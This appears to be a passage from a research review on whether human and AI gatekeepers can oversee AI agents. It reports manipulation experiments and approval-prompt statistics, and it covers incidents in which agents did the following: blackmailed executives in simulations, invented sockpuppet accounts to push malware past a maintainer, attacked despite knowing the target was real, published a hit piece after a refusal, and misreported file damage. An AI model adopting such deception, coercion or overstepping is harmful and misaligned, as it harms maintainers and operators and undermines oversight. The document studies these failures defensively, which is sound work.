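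Click counts cannot show whether a deadline worked by cutting checks short or by making refusal seem riskier, but some results hint at each. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* also describes an experiment on 7,225 undergraduates in which an email threatening the student's course registration had a click rate of 37.3%, against an average of 13.3% across all eight conditions. Ignoring that email seemed to put something the student needed at risk. The employees Williams and colleagues studied said they relied on whether the sender looked authentic, but it was urgency and authority that predicted their clicks, so they may have checked less than they thought.

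Payments are a better comparison for the Friday transfer than clicks on a link, which cost no money at the time. *Modeling Behavioral Signals in Job Scams* (2026) examined 37 encounters with fake job offers. Payments were so concentrated in the encounters with time pressure that the odds ratio, the usual measure of association, was infinite. The sample is too small to give a good estimate of the effect's size. The scammers may also have reserved their deadlines for people who already seemed about to pay.

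### Persuasion by language models

Unlike a single email, a language model can answer objections and try another argument. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 233 people hypothetical choices about purchases or emotional problems. Each choice had one good option and three harmful ones, such as an excessive or non-existent product. Participants rated the options before and after talking to one of three AI assistants. One tried to help, one had a hidden aim of promoting a harmful option, and one had the same aim plus a set of psychological tactics.

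In the purchase scenarios, about 60% of choices moved to a harmful option after a conversation with either manipulative assistant. The rate for the honest assistant is 35.8% in the paper's abstract and 28.3% in its results, so manipulation added between 24 and 33 percentage points. For emotional problems, the rates were about 42% with the manipulative assistants and 12.8% with the honest one.

The tactics made almost no difference to these rates. The assistant with tactics relied mainly on pleasant feelings, diversion and justification, and used urgency in only 3% of its replies about purchases. Most people found the manipulative assistants helpful. For purchases, 13.2% mentioned signs of a hidden motive when the assistant had no special tactics, compared with 28.9% when it did. A hijacked agent could therefore do better by calmly recommending the new account than by demanding payment today.

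#### Changed opinions and changed actions

Sabour and colleagues' participants had no money at stake. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports Google DeepMind experiments that measured both the opinions and the actions of 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. One group read cards with one-sided arguments. The others talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of moving them towards one side. In some conversations it was also told to use manipulative tactics, such as guilt, fear and false urgency, and in the rest it was told not to deceive. The percentages below are calculated from the paper's counts and odds ratios.

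| Outcome | Cards | AI with a hidden goal | AI told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to the other investment fund | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Staked a real bonus on their chosen funds | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Switched sides on a public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Agreed to sign a petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Agreed to donate part of their bonus | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Switched to the other health supplement | 46% | 41% | 55% |
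| Gave up part of their bonus for a supplement | 10% | 10% | 11% |

Opinions about investments and policies moved much more than actions did. The rows are not strictly comparable, since only people who started with the opposite view could switch, while everyone could act. The bonus row does not show whether people followed the model's advice, because those who staked their bonus put it on whatever funds they had chosen.

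Instructing the model to manipulate again added little, although in the policy conversations it raised the share of replies with a manipulative tactic from 8.8% to 30.3%. People in conversations that contained appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to move towards the model's side. Such appeals may backfire, or the model may have used them when a person was already resisting.

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, reports larger effects on action. In two experiments with 14,779 British adults, AI models tried to persuade people to sign real petitions under their own names. Conversations lasted about seven minutes, and signing rose by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. The comparison group had chatted with an AI about something unrelated,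 whereas DeepMind's had read one-sided arguments, which probably explains part of the gap between the two teams' results.

The versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 conditions in the first experiment and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second. Supplying facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst of the eight strategies for getting people to sign, though it still raised signing by 16.2 points. Opinions changed mostly among people who did not support the cause, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did.

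An operator who is used to harmless prompts may be more like those existing supporters. She already expects to approve, so an attacker only has to get her to click before she looks further, not change her mind. Studies of opinion may therefore not predict approval well, even very large ones such as AISI's *How do AI models persuade?*, which describes experiments on political attitudes with 19 models and over 76,000 people. Signing a petition is also a small commitment, and it is unclear whether seven minutes of conversation could get an operator to approve a €48,000 payment.

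#### How much the agent may write

Models are now better at persuasion than skilled people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared them with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters had chosen and researched the topics and could win up to £1,000. The AI shifted opinions by 4.6 percentage points more than the debaters. In another experiment, it was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations to Save the Children.

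Much of the AI's advantage in debate came from volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had since had about eight hours of coaching. A firm could apply the same limit to the text an agent attaches to its requests, but the agent would still be as persuasive as a trained debater. If facts matter less for actions than for opinions, as in the petition study, shorter messages may also do less to prevent mistaken approvals.

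### Threats from an agent

*Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) describes simulations in which AI agents could threaten the people in charge of them. In the best-known one, a model managed a fictional company's email. The emails showed that an executive planned to shut the model down that afternoon and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each threatened him in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 did in 80%, all without being told to.

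The researchers had deliberately left the models few other ways to avoid the shutdown, so these rates do not describe ordinary use. The executive was also fictional, so the simulations measured whether a model would send a threat, not how a real operator would respond to one.

*Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested later models by instructing them to threaten an AI reviewer. In three review tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.20 and Kimi K2.6 made threats in nearly every run. In 64% to 91% of runs, they used tools that raised the risk of harm to a named person, such as a report to human resources about a project lead. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost never expressed a threat, and Sonnet refused the assignment in 95% of runs. These results can't be used to measure the apparently large change from Claude Opus 4, because that model was tested on whether it would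 choose to make threats, not whether it would obey an order to make them.

### Whether an AI reviewer resists better

Smith and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether pressure worked on the reviewer. One agent submitted something the reviewer should reject, such as code with a security flaw, and had instructions to persuade, deceive or coerce the reviewer into approving it. The reviewer had a written policy and could look up the facts. In the code task, it could also run a security test that would expose the flaw, and its policy stated that urgency, business pressure and consequences for the organisation did not affect how serious a flaw was.

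Without pressure, the reviewers approved about 8% of the flawed submissions across the three tasks. The table shows the percentage-point change in approvals when the other agent had instructions to apply each kind of pressure.

| Review task | Persuasion | Deception | Coercion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy compliance | +16 | +37 | −1 |
| Computer code | +27 | +31 | +14 |
| Research methods | +10 | +14 | +9 |

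Coercion had its largest effect in the one task whose policy ruled out considering urgency and consequences. In the privacy task, the reviewer had more freedom to interpret the rules, yet threats made no detectable difference. The tasks differ in many other ways, so a strict policy probably doesn't make coercion more effective, but it wasn't enough to prevent it here.

Some of the increase came from persistence. The comparison runs ended at the reviewer's first decision, while in the pressure runs the attacker tried again after a rejection, sending up to four messages in all. Even in coercion runs where the attacker never stated a threat, the approval rate was about six percentage points above the comparison rate. This effect isn't due to threats, but it is realistic, because an agent that asks again after a refusal would get the same benefit.

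The reviewers seemed to handle threats well. When they rejected a submission after a threat, they named the coercion 80% of the time and usually added that it had no bearing on their assessment. When they approved one, they never gave the threat as a reason. Claude Opus 4.6, which made almost no threats, won approval about as often as Kimi K2.6, which made threats in 98% of its runs. Threats nearly always came with arguments, so the reviewers may have been persuaded by the arguments instead. Smith and colleagues also suggest that, as in human conflicts, an argument may give the threatened side a respectable excuse for backing down.

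False statements were much more effective. They also appeared in 57% of the persuasion runs, where the instructions forbade them. In the code task, attackers often won approval with claims about how the program would run, such as which traffic could reach it. The reviewer could not check these claims but repeated them as facts. Its policy excluded urgency as an argument but did not guard against false claims about the system.

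Nobody gave the same submissions to human reviewers, so there is no direct comparison between them and the AI. The AI is probably the safer choice against plain threats and invented deadlines, because it has no career to protect and doesn't tire over a shift, whereas Hofling's nurses obeyed an order that came with no threat. But it is less able to check a lie about facts outside its files than a clerk who can phone the supplier. An attacker may also be able to test messages on a copy of the same model until one works, which is impossible with a particular clerk.

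Newer or better-equipped reviewers might resist more than those tested. Smith and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two smaller models, GPT-5.4 mini and Gemma 4, with step-by-step reasoning switched off in these tasks.

### A person, a prompt and pressure together

None of these experiments puts a real operator, an agent's approval prompt and deliberate pressure together. Each leaves out at least one of them:

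| Study | A real person decides | The decision is about an agent's action | Someone applies pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hofling and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes |
| Sabour and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes |
| Yan | Yes | Yes | No |
| Smith and colleagues | No | Yes | Yes |
| Tang and colleagues | Yes | Yes, on video | Only through website design |

Tang and colleagues come closest, but their participants watched recordings, so the agent could not respond to a refusal. Li and colleagues' participants faced hijacked agents, but most had no particular action to allow or refuse.

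The missing experiment would not be hard to design. *Correction or Manipulation?* (2026) has a suitable design, although it tests AI agents instead of people. A user presses a customer-service agent to change the email address on an account, which company policy allows only after valid verification. The pressure rises step by step, and each verification state is also tested in a conversation without pressure. Putting a person in the agent's place would separate the effect of pressure from the effect of the facts. Changing only the command shown on the screen, as Anthropic did, would make a wrong approval harmless.

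The experiment would not need many people either. If operators refused 60% of harmful proposals when left alone, as they did in Yan's study, and 45% under a false deadline, about 170 people per group, each making one decision, would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Deadlines and borrowed authority would be fairly easy to test this way, since companies already send their staff fake phishing emails. Threats would be harder, because a convincing threat can distress the recipient even if nobody means to carry it out.

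## Usage records and surveys of people who oversee agents

Software can log how operators answer approval prompts in their everyday work. These logs cover far more decisions than any experiment, and the operators have their own files and deadlines at stake. But because researchers didn't plant the harmful proposals, they don't know how many there were. They therefore can't calculate what share the operators caught, and have to infer attention from other signs, such as how often operators approve, comment or interrupt.

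### What a 97% approval rate can mean

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users approve 97% of the prompts that ask permission for a single action. Its engineering post *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published earlier that year, gave the figure as 93%. The company thinks many users approve by reflex, though it acknowledges that most of the prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

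If most requests are safe, a high approval rate shows almost nothing about how well people check them. In the earlier example of 10,000 requests, 20 of them harmful, a 97% approval rate leaves 300 refusals. Those could include all 20 harmful requests or none, so the catch rate could be anything from 0% to 100%. A perfect reviewer would approve 99.8% of the requests, more than these users do. The rise from 93% to 97% may have happened because users grew careless or because the agent started proposing fewer bad actions.

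Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, so they are willing to say no to it. Plans are probably easier to judge than commands, because a plan describes the work before it starts, while a request to approve a command interrupts the work and the command may be hard to read. But users also commonly reject a plan because they want a different approach, so the 39% doesn't measure how often they catch problems.

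The 97% also leaves out every action that ran without a prompt. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with prompts switched off, and 62% of users have at some point switched them off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. Among users of the command-line version, 49.5% have written a rule that lets certain commands through, and many of these rules are broader than they look. For example, a rule that allows anything run with Python also allows a Python program that deletes files. Anthropic counts 5% who allow every shell command and another 43% whose rules allow nearly as much. It is unclear whether these are shares of all users or only of those with rules, so the share of users whose rules have in effect removed the approval step is either about 48% or about 24%.

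### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also tried to measure harm directly. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model then scored each session from 0 to 10 on the severity of any harm and, separately, from 0 to 10 on how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. A severity of 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a live database.

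In 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval, the agent did serious harm (severity 7 or above) that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with auto mode, the automated filter. Manual approval also did worse at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

These are shares of flagged sessions, which may differ from the shares of all sessions. For example, if each mode had 10,000 sessions and 63 of them involved serious harm, the rate of serious harm would be the same in both. But if a safety system flagged all the harmful sessions, and flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 automatic ones in total, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions it flagged in either mode.

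Users also chose their own mode, since auto mode was not yet the default. Anthropic advises users to review high-stakes production changes themselves, and those who do so put the most dangerous work in the manual group. Manual approval could then look worse than auto mode even if it prevented much harm.

The grading can also be wrong, because the second scale relies on a model to judge what the user agreed to. Auto mode's filter makes mistakes on the same kind of judgment. In the tests described in Anthropic's engineering post, it let through 17% of 52 dangerous actions from real sessions. In most of the misses that the company examined, the filter had detected the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had authorised the action. For instance, a user who asks an agent to clean up a pull request has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. A grader that made the same mistake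 would also treat such actions as authorised, and auto mode would seem safer than it is. Anthropic does not name the grading model, but models from the same developer tend to share errors.

The 52 actions came from sessions in which Anthropic's employees had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so people had caught some of them at the prompt. The post acknowledges that switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action. It also reports that the filter wrongly blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions in employees' ordinary work, so auto mode probably did not beat the 1,053 paid testers merely by blocking nearly everything.

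The filter may well have caused part of the gap between 6.3% and 2.4%. To find out how much, Anthropic would have to assign the two modes at random and count harm in all sessions.

### Experienced users approve less and interrupt more

A user who turns off approval prompts can still watch the agent and stop it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that newer users let Claude Code run with every action approved automatically in about 20% of their sessions, and that this rose to more than 40% by their 750th session. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work by the agent), compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions.

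Anthropic concludes that experienced users move from approving each step to monitoring the work and intervening when needed. This is plausible, but some of the increase in interruptions would happen anyway, because users who have switched off approval prompts can no longer redirect the agent at the next prompt and have to interrupt it instead. The company adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, and that the default settings push beginners towards approving each action. Users who reach 750 sessions may also have been different from the start from those who gave up after ten.

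Most user interruptions are ordinary steering and have little to do with danger. Among 500,000 interruptions classified by a model, the most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The other common reasons were that users had enough help already, wanted to do the next step themselves, or had changed their minds. Some of the corrections may have prevented harm.

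Interrupting an agent also prevents only the actions it hasn't yet taken. The clerk could halt an agent after the tenth of sixty payments, but she couldn't recover the first ten. Anthropic notes that software is unusually easy to supervise this way because people can test the results before releasing them. The company estimates that only 0.8% of agent actions through its developer interface were irreversible. If that is roughly right, a firm could require approval for every irreversible action and still rarely have to ask for it.

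Humans were also involved in a smaller share of actions on complex tasks (67%) than on the simplest ones (87%). Anthropic regards both figures as upper limits.

### Four hundred reviewers of agents' code

Code review leaves a more detailed record than a click on "allow". On GitHub, the website where many open-source projects keep their code, reviewers can approve a pull request, ask for changes or just comment, and the site dates every review. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) used these records to follow 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from AI agents. Together they wrote 11,429 reviews over about seven months of 2025. The researchers put each person's reviews in date order and divided them into tenths.

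| | First tenth of reviews | Last tenth of reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Asked for changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

Comparing the first half of each person's reviews with the second half gives a smaller rise in approval, from 30.1% to 36.8%. The approval rate rose for 52% of reviewers and fell for 28%.

Approval of agents' code rose from 30.7% in January 2025 to 41.7% in July, while approval of human-written code in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June. So reviewers had not become more lenient in general. The agents' pull requests had not become shorter either, a change that might have made them easier to approve.

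#### Habituation or earned trust

Yu and colleagues think habituation best explains the rise in reviewers' approval rates. Reviewers whose approval rate rose most also tended to cut their comments most. The researchers argue that reviewers who had simply learned that the agents were reliable would have approved more often but inspected the code as closely as before.

That argument is weaker than it looks, because reviewers often comment when they have found something wrong, so better code would also bring fewer comments and more approvals. The code may have improved, since all four main agents in the study received updates during 2025. A reviewer with good evidence that an agent is reliable might also sensibly spend less time on its work. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no direct measure of code quality, and that rising approval would be rational if the agents had improved.

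Their one reply is that an update reaches new and experienced reviewers on the same day, so if better agents were the whole explanation, approval should depend on the date rather than the reviewer's experience. In their analysis, experience mattered more. But half of the reviewers had written 17 reviews or fewer, and each person's experience grew over time, so the effects of date and experience are hard to separate.

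Trust in an agent can also grow without much evidence that its work is good. *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,262 changes that agents proposed to make software faster. Maintainers accepted 31% to 37% of changes from agents with little track record in the project, and 70% from agents with a strong one. Accepted and rejected changes did not differ detectably in the kind of fix or in the tests and measurements that came with it.

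Qi and colleagues then ran 30 of the accepted changes. Eighteen produced the claimed improvement and three produced a smaller one, but nine brought no significant gain or made things worse. An agent can therefore earn a good record partly from changes that didn't work, and that record helps get its next change accepted.

Other studies of pull requests do not show a steady decline in oversight. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that in mid-2025 more than half of agents' accepted pull requests had received no human review. By early 2026 that share had fallen towards 14%, the usual level for human-written code. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that acceptance rates fluctuated over four quarters with no lasting trend.

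These findings can all be true, since more pull requests may get a review while each experienced reviewer writes less. The results also depend on what counts as a review. For 40.1% of agents' pull requests, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had set the agent to work. Agarwal and colleagues found that agents' code gets either more or less independent review than human code, depending on whether that developer counts as a reviewer.

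Habituation and earned trust probably both played a part in 2025. Researchers could separate the two by planting known faults in pull requests and checking whether reviewers miss more after a hundred reviews than after ten.

### When users report damaged files

Some users publicly describe what happened after an agent damaged their files. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 reports of coding agents misusing files, published between February 2024 and March 2026. Of these, 158 involved confirmed harm, and the rest described either demonstrated attacks or weaknesses that had not yet harmed anyone.

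Weak or missing user review contributed to 105 of the 290 cases. In 80 of these, the agent had automatic approval. In 31, the approval prompt did not give the user enough information, and a few cases had both problems. Most of these users had therefore chosen not to see a prompt, rather than misjudging one. One person turned off a tool's protection against deletion so that the agent could clear up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

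The 31 uninformative prompts all showed the command but not what it would do to the user's files. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains, which the prompt doesn't show. Other commands were long lines of code that few people could follow in the middle of a task. Reading such prompts more carefully helps only a little.

The agent may not notice the damage either. In 68% of the cases where the reports described its reaction, it carried on as if nothing had happened, and in another 11% it gave a false account of events. Users could not fully restore their files in 40% of the cases where the reports covered recovery.

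These counts can't be turned into failure rates, because people often post about losing a project but rarely about an approval prompt that prevented a loss. A collection like this would look much the same whether prompts stopped 10% or 90% of dangerous commands. It is much better evidence of how approvals fail than of how often they do.

### What developers say they do

Surveys can cover habits that logs don't capture. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers who use coding agents how carefully they review code and how closely they look at actions before approving them. The survey covered seven types of action, including reading secret files, running destructive commands and connecting to outside services.

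Of the 105 developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among the other developers, 67% did so, a difference that chance could easily explain. But developers who inspected the exact lines an agent had changed were less likely to skip close review for four of the riskier types of action, including destructive commands.

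Developers may review code more carefully than action prompts because code stays on the screen and they can return to it. To answer an action prompt, they have to predict what the action will do while they are in the middle of other work, and some actions, such as reading a password file, leave no trace in the finished code. Only 20% of the developers kept or checked a log of what their agents did, so most had little chance of discovering a bad approval later.

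Wu and colleagues found that developers who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to approve actions without close review than those who had not (70% against 43%). The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. This adjustment matters because heavier users may both hear of more problems and approve more actions without close review.

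For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permission requests. Of these, 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third had become less careful over time, but 76.6% checked more carefully when an agent wanted to write, delete or gain extra privileges. Focusing limited attention on those requests is sensible if the prompt reveals the risk, but the setup script in Zhong and colleagues' example would not look like a deletion.

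In the interviews, one developer imagined having a delivery due in three hours and said, "I'm not going to read anything." Another had refused several of an agent's requests, and the agent then stopped asking and continued in some other way. The developer could not tell whether the new approach complied with the refusals.

#### The limits of self-reports

People may not remember how closely they read a prompt last month, and few like to admit that they didn't read it. Their answers also depend on how the question is worded. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 70.1% said they paid close attention to permissions, while 47.7% said they read the requests carefully.

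Approving without close review can also be reasonable. A developer who lets an agent run the same harmless test for the fiftieth time would count towards Wu and colleagues' 61%, as would one who lets it read a password file unchecked. They did not ask which actions people had already allowed in their settings, so some respondents may have been describing prompts they rarely see. The sample is also unusual, because the researchers discarded 380 of 583 submissions, mostly for being completed too quickly, and the remaining respondents had all chosen to take part.

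Developers also cannot report mistakes they didn't notice, and they may misremember their checks, as the pilots in the cockpit experiments did. Self-reports therefore probably make oversight look better than it is, though nobody has compared these developers' answers with their logs.

### Few known attacks

Nearly all of this evidence comes from ordinary work, in which the agent was trying to help and any harm was an accident. Prompt injection contributed to only 21 of the 290 file reports. The Claude Code approval figures and the code-review records do not separate requests that an attacker had influenced from other requests, and the surveys had no question about whether anyone had lied to the respondents to win an approval.

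A successful deception would be hard to find in such records. If the clerk approved the Friday transfer, the log would contain one more approval, and she would probably say in a survey, perhaps correctly, that she had read the request carefully. Fading attention makes crude fraud easier because nobody looks at the account number, but a good forgery can also fool someone who does look. We cannot work out how often that happens from the number of prompts people approve on a normal day.

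## Incident reports of pressure on human gatekeepers

Approval logs rarely show that someone lied to the operator, but incident reports sometimes do, because investigators or victims have reviewed what the operator saw and why they approved or refused. The fullest account involving an AI agent comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced models. In July 2026, an agent it was testing tried to get malicious code into a stranger's software project and invented a second person to vouch for it.

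### A student against two invented users

An agent running on Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 was tasked with retrieving a protected piece of data from a small simulated network. When its permitted attempts failed, it searched GitHub for software that the network might download (Constantin, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*). It picked myNetwork, a network-scanning program whose developer had no connection with the test.

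The maintainer of myNetwork had to accept or refuse the agent's pull request. In *UK Cyber Test*, Gooding describes the request as a plausible bug fix with malware hidden behind it. The agent also sent the maintainer messages under invented names, asking for the change to be included in a release. AISI could not establish whether the maintainer opened the messages.

The first person to object, Sinan Can Demir, had no authority over the project. He was a 24-year-old computer science student in Texas, looking for projects to improve his CV after more than 20 unsuccessful internship applications. He spotted the malware and posted a warning on the project's page. In a Reuters interview that Carrier Management (2026) republished, he described what followed. The agent used the account behind the pull request to insist that the change was harmless. It repeated this claim from a second account, in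 the name of Lena Brandt, an engineer in Germany, and pressed the maintainer to accept the change.

Willison (2026) reproduces part of AISI's technical report, including a summary of the agent's reasoning. The agent planned to post the second comment a few minutes after the first so that the two would look independent. The first account then thanked the second for its "independent verification".

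Demir said the replies "made me second-guess whether I was wrongly accusing someone." Two people seemed to disagree with him, and one of them seemed to have no stake. The agent had written both comments, so the second added no evidence to the first. It was exploiting the correlation neglect that Amin and colleagues describe.

But the dispute was about a fact that Demir could check, because the code was public. He ran it in an isolated environment and used Anthropic's own chatbot, Claude, to help assess it, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*. Gooding places the test before Demir's warning, while SC Media places it after the argument had started. Demir held firm, and the agent edited its earlier posts and said the malware was left over from private testing. The maintainer ended the argument by closing the pull request for security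 reasons.

Checking the code was itself risky. While Demir was running it, the agent could briefly run commands inside his isolated environment, though Gooding reports that it got no credentials and did not escape. If Demir had run the same test on his ordinary machine, the agent might have gained access to it. A clerk takes a similar risk when opening a suspicious invoice to check whether it is genuine.

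### Why AISI called the margin narrow

AISI's *Incident Report* describes permissive test conditions. The institute ran seven models a total of 122 times on two simulated networks. It gave the agents open access to the internet and switched off the filters developers normally use to block hacking. It had no monitoring that could stop an action as it happened, and it had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people. In some runs, including the one Demir interrupted, a mistake in the instructions also ruled out the intended solution. That mistake can't fully explain why agents went out of bounds, because they also did so in some runs with correct instructions.

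In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Nine of the ten were among the 43 runs with Mythos 5 (21%), according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The tenth used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. These rates cover any action outside the test, including many that involved no conversation with anyone, so they don't measure how often an agent will press a person. The campaign against the maintainer came from a single run that lasted 34.5 hours. In another run, GitHub suspended an account the agent was using, and the agent appealed while posing as a human.

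AISI's main caveat is that it saw a small number of events under very specific conditions and cannot say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. It was also unsure when, if ever, the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. It found no resulting harm, but judged that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow because the outcome depended on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier.

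That judgement looks fair. AISI credits a human maintainer with catching the code, but the published details suggest that a passer-by caught it first. The maintainer might have refused it anyway. Demir could easily have been working on a different project that week.

The human check still seems to have been worth having. Gooding compares the incident with one of Anthropic's own tests, in which Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software. No maintainer had to approve that upload, and the package ran on 15 real systems before PyPI removed it. AISI could find no damage from the incident in which the same model did need a human's approval. This is weak evidence, because there was only one incident of each kind and the two tests differed in other ways.

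### Telling the agent that its target is real

After the incident, AISI tested whether the agent would stop on learning that it was harming someone. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) edited the notes that the agent had kept of its own work, as they stood when it was about to submit the malicious code. Each edit added a piece of evidence that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. The researchers then let the agent continue, with another program simulating the internet, and separately asked it about the situation.

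After an average of about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. It still attacked in every run, even after 16 edits. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the notes, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

Five of the six other models in this comparison also often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people. So an operator learns less than she might think by asking an agent whether its proposal is safe. The agent could correctly explain to the clerk the risks of paying into a new account and still try to make the payment.

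Mythos 5 often justified its actions by concluding that the maintainer was a simulated character. For example, it inferred that the maintainer must be an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although plenty of human programmers keep such files. All the clearly invalid arguments that Järviniemi and colleagues found were for the maintainer being simulated. They call this motivated reasoning, but the evidence for it comes partly from the model's own written reasoning, which may not accurately reflect why it acted.

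#### Whether newer models behave better

The same team built 100 simulated security exercises and measured how often eight models tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32%. The other six models did so in 8% of runs or fewer, and two of them, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5, never did.

The models' stated reasons for stopping short also differed. The newer Claude models mostly wrote that the attack would be harmful or out of scope, while Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly wrote about practical obstacles. A maintainer who refuses a pull request is one such obstacle. GPT-5.5 might have gone further if the attack had been easier, so its score of zero is less reassuring than Opus 5.5's.

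Anthropic's newer models began the same attack far less often in the company's own replays too, according to Constantin. But Järviniemi and colleagues are not sure this is progress, because the newer models were much better at recognising a test and may have behaved well for that reason. GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, might be more careful with people it believed were real, since it stated in 89% of runs that the responses it was getting were fabricated.

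AISI ran the test and Anthropic built the model, so both had a stake in how they explained the incident, though Anthropic called it "a serious failure of alignment". In August, AISI said it intended to have METR, an independent evaluator, review the incident. Järviniemi and colleagues report that AISI is sharing the transcripts with METR for the review. METR has a separate agreement with Anthropic to investigate the company's own test incidents, including the PyPI upload.

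### Retaliation for a refusal

In AISI's test, the agent tried to persuade the maintainer to give approval. In February 2026, another agent failed to persuade a maintainer and publicly attacked him after he refused it. The maintainer, Scott Shambaugh, is a volunteer who works on Matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. He described the incident in a series of blog posts, beginning with *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*.

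An agent called MJ Rathbun sent Matplotlib a pull request that slightly improved its speed. Willison (2026) notes that the project had labelled the task a "good first issue", meaning one suited to newcomers. PC Gamer's *A human software engineer rejected an AI agent's code change request* explains that Shambaugh closed the request because the task was open only to human contributors. The agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written about him. The post accused Shambaugh by name of prejudice and "gatekeeping", and complained that he had closed the request even though the code had nothing wrong with it. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue OpenClaw AI wrote and published 'hit piece' on a Python developer* reports that the agent later backtracked and apologised.

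Shambaugh only had to recognise that an AI had written the code, which Willison thought was obvious from the account, and apply the project's rule. He did not have to judge the code's quality, so the decision was quick and hard to argue with. Rejecting the code on authorship also gave the agent its grievance, since a maintainer who turns down working code because of who wrote it is easy to portray as unfair.

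The post did not get the code accepted. Public shaming can still work as coercion after the decision, because other maintainers see that they may be shamed too if they refuse. An agent can also research a person and write a post about him in minutes.

The attack also spread beyond one blog. Ars Technica covered the dispute and attributed to Shambaugh statements he had never made. He pointed out that a second AI seemed to have invented false information about him, and that a major news outlet had published it. Ars Technica later withdrew the article, according to the 404 Media headline *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*. Shambaugh's refusal of a minor code change exposed him to more than the unpleasant phone call a clerk risks by delaying a payment, because future employers and other people's agents can find the attack online.

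#### The person behind MJ Rathbun

At first nobody admitted to running the agent. Its owner later contacted Shambaugh anonymously, and Shambaugh described the exchange in a post, a copy of which is on Longterm Wiki. The owner called the agent a social experiment to see whether it could contribute to open-source scientific software. It ran on OpenClaw, a program that lets a language model act by itself through its own accounts. The owner switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything the agent was doing. The owner did not explain why the agent kept running for six days after the attack on Shambaugh appeared.

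Most of this account comes from an anonymous person with good reason to play down their own part. 404 Media also warns that people have often passed off their own activity as the work of agents. The agent may well have written and published the post unprompted, but the published evidence is inconclusive. Whether it did hardly mattered to Shambaugh at the time, because he had a public accusation to deal with and nobody to complain to. It should matter more to a firm that runs agents, because a named owner obliged to answer complaints could have switched this agent off on the first day.

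### A maintainer who gave in

In 2026, an AI agent working through an established contributor's account proposed an incorrect fix to the installer for Fedora, a version of the Linux operating system. When a maintainer objected, the agent kept replying with generated justifications until the maintainer gave in and accepted the change, according to It's FOSS. The team later reversed it, but two related changes had already gone out in a release.

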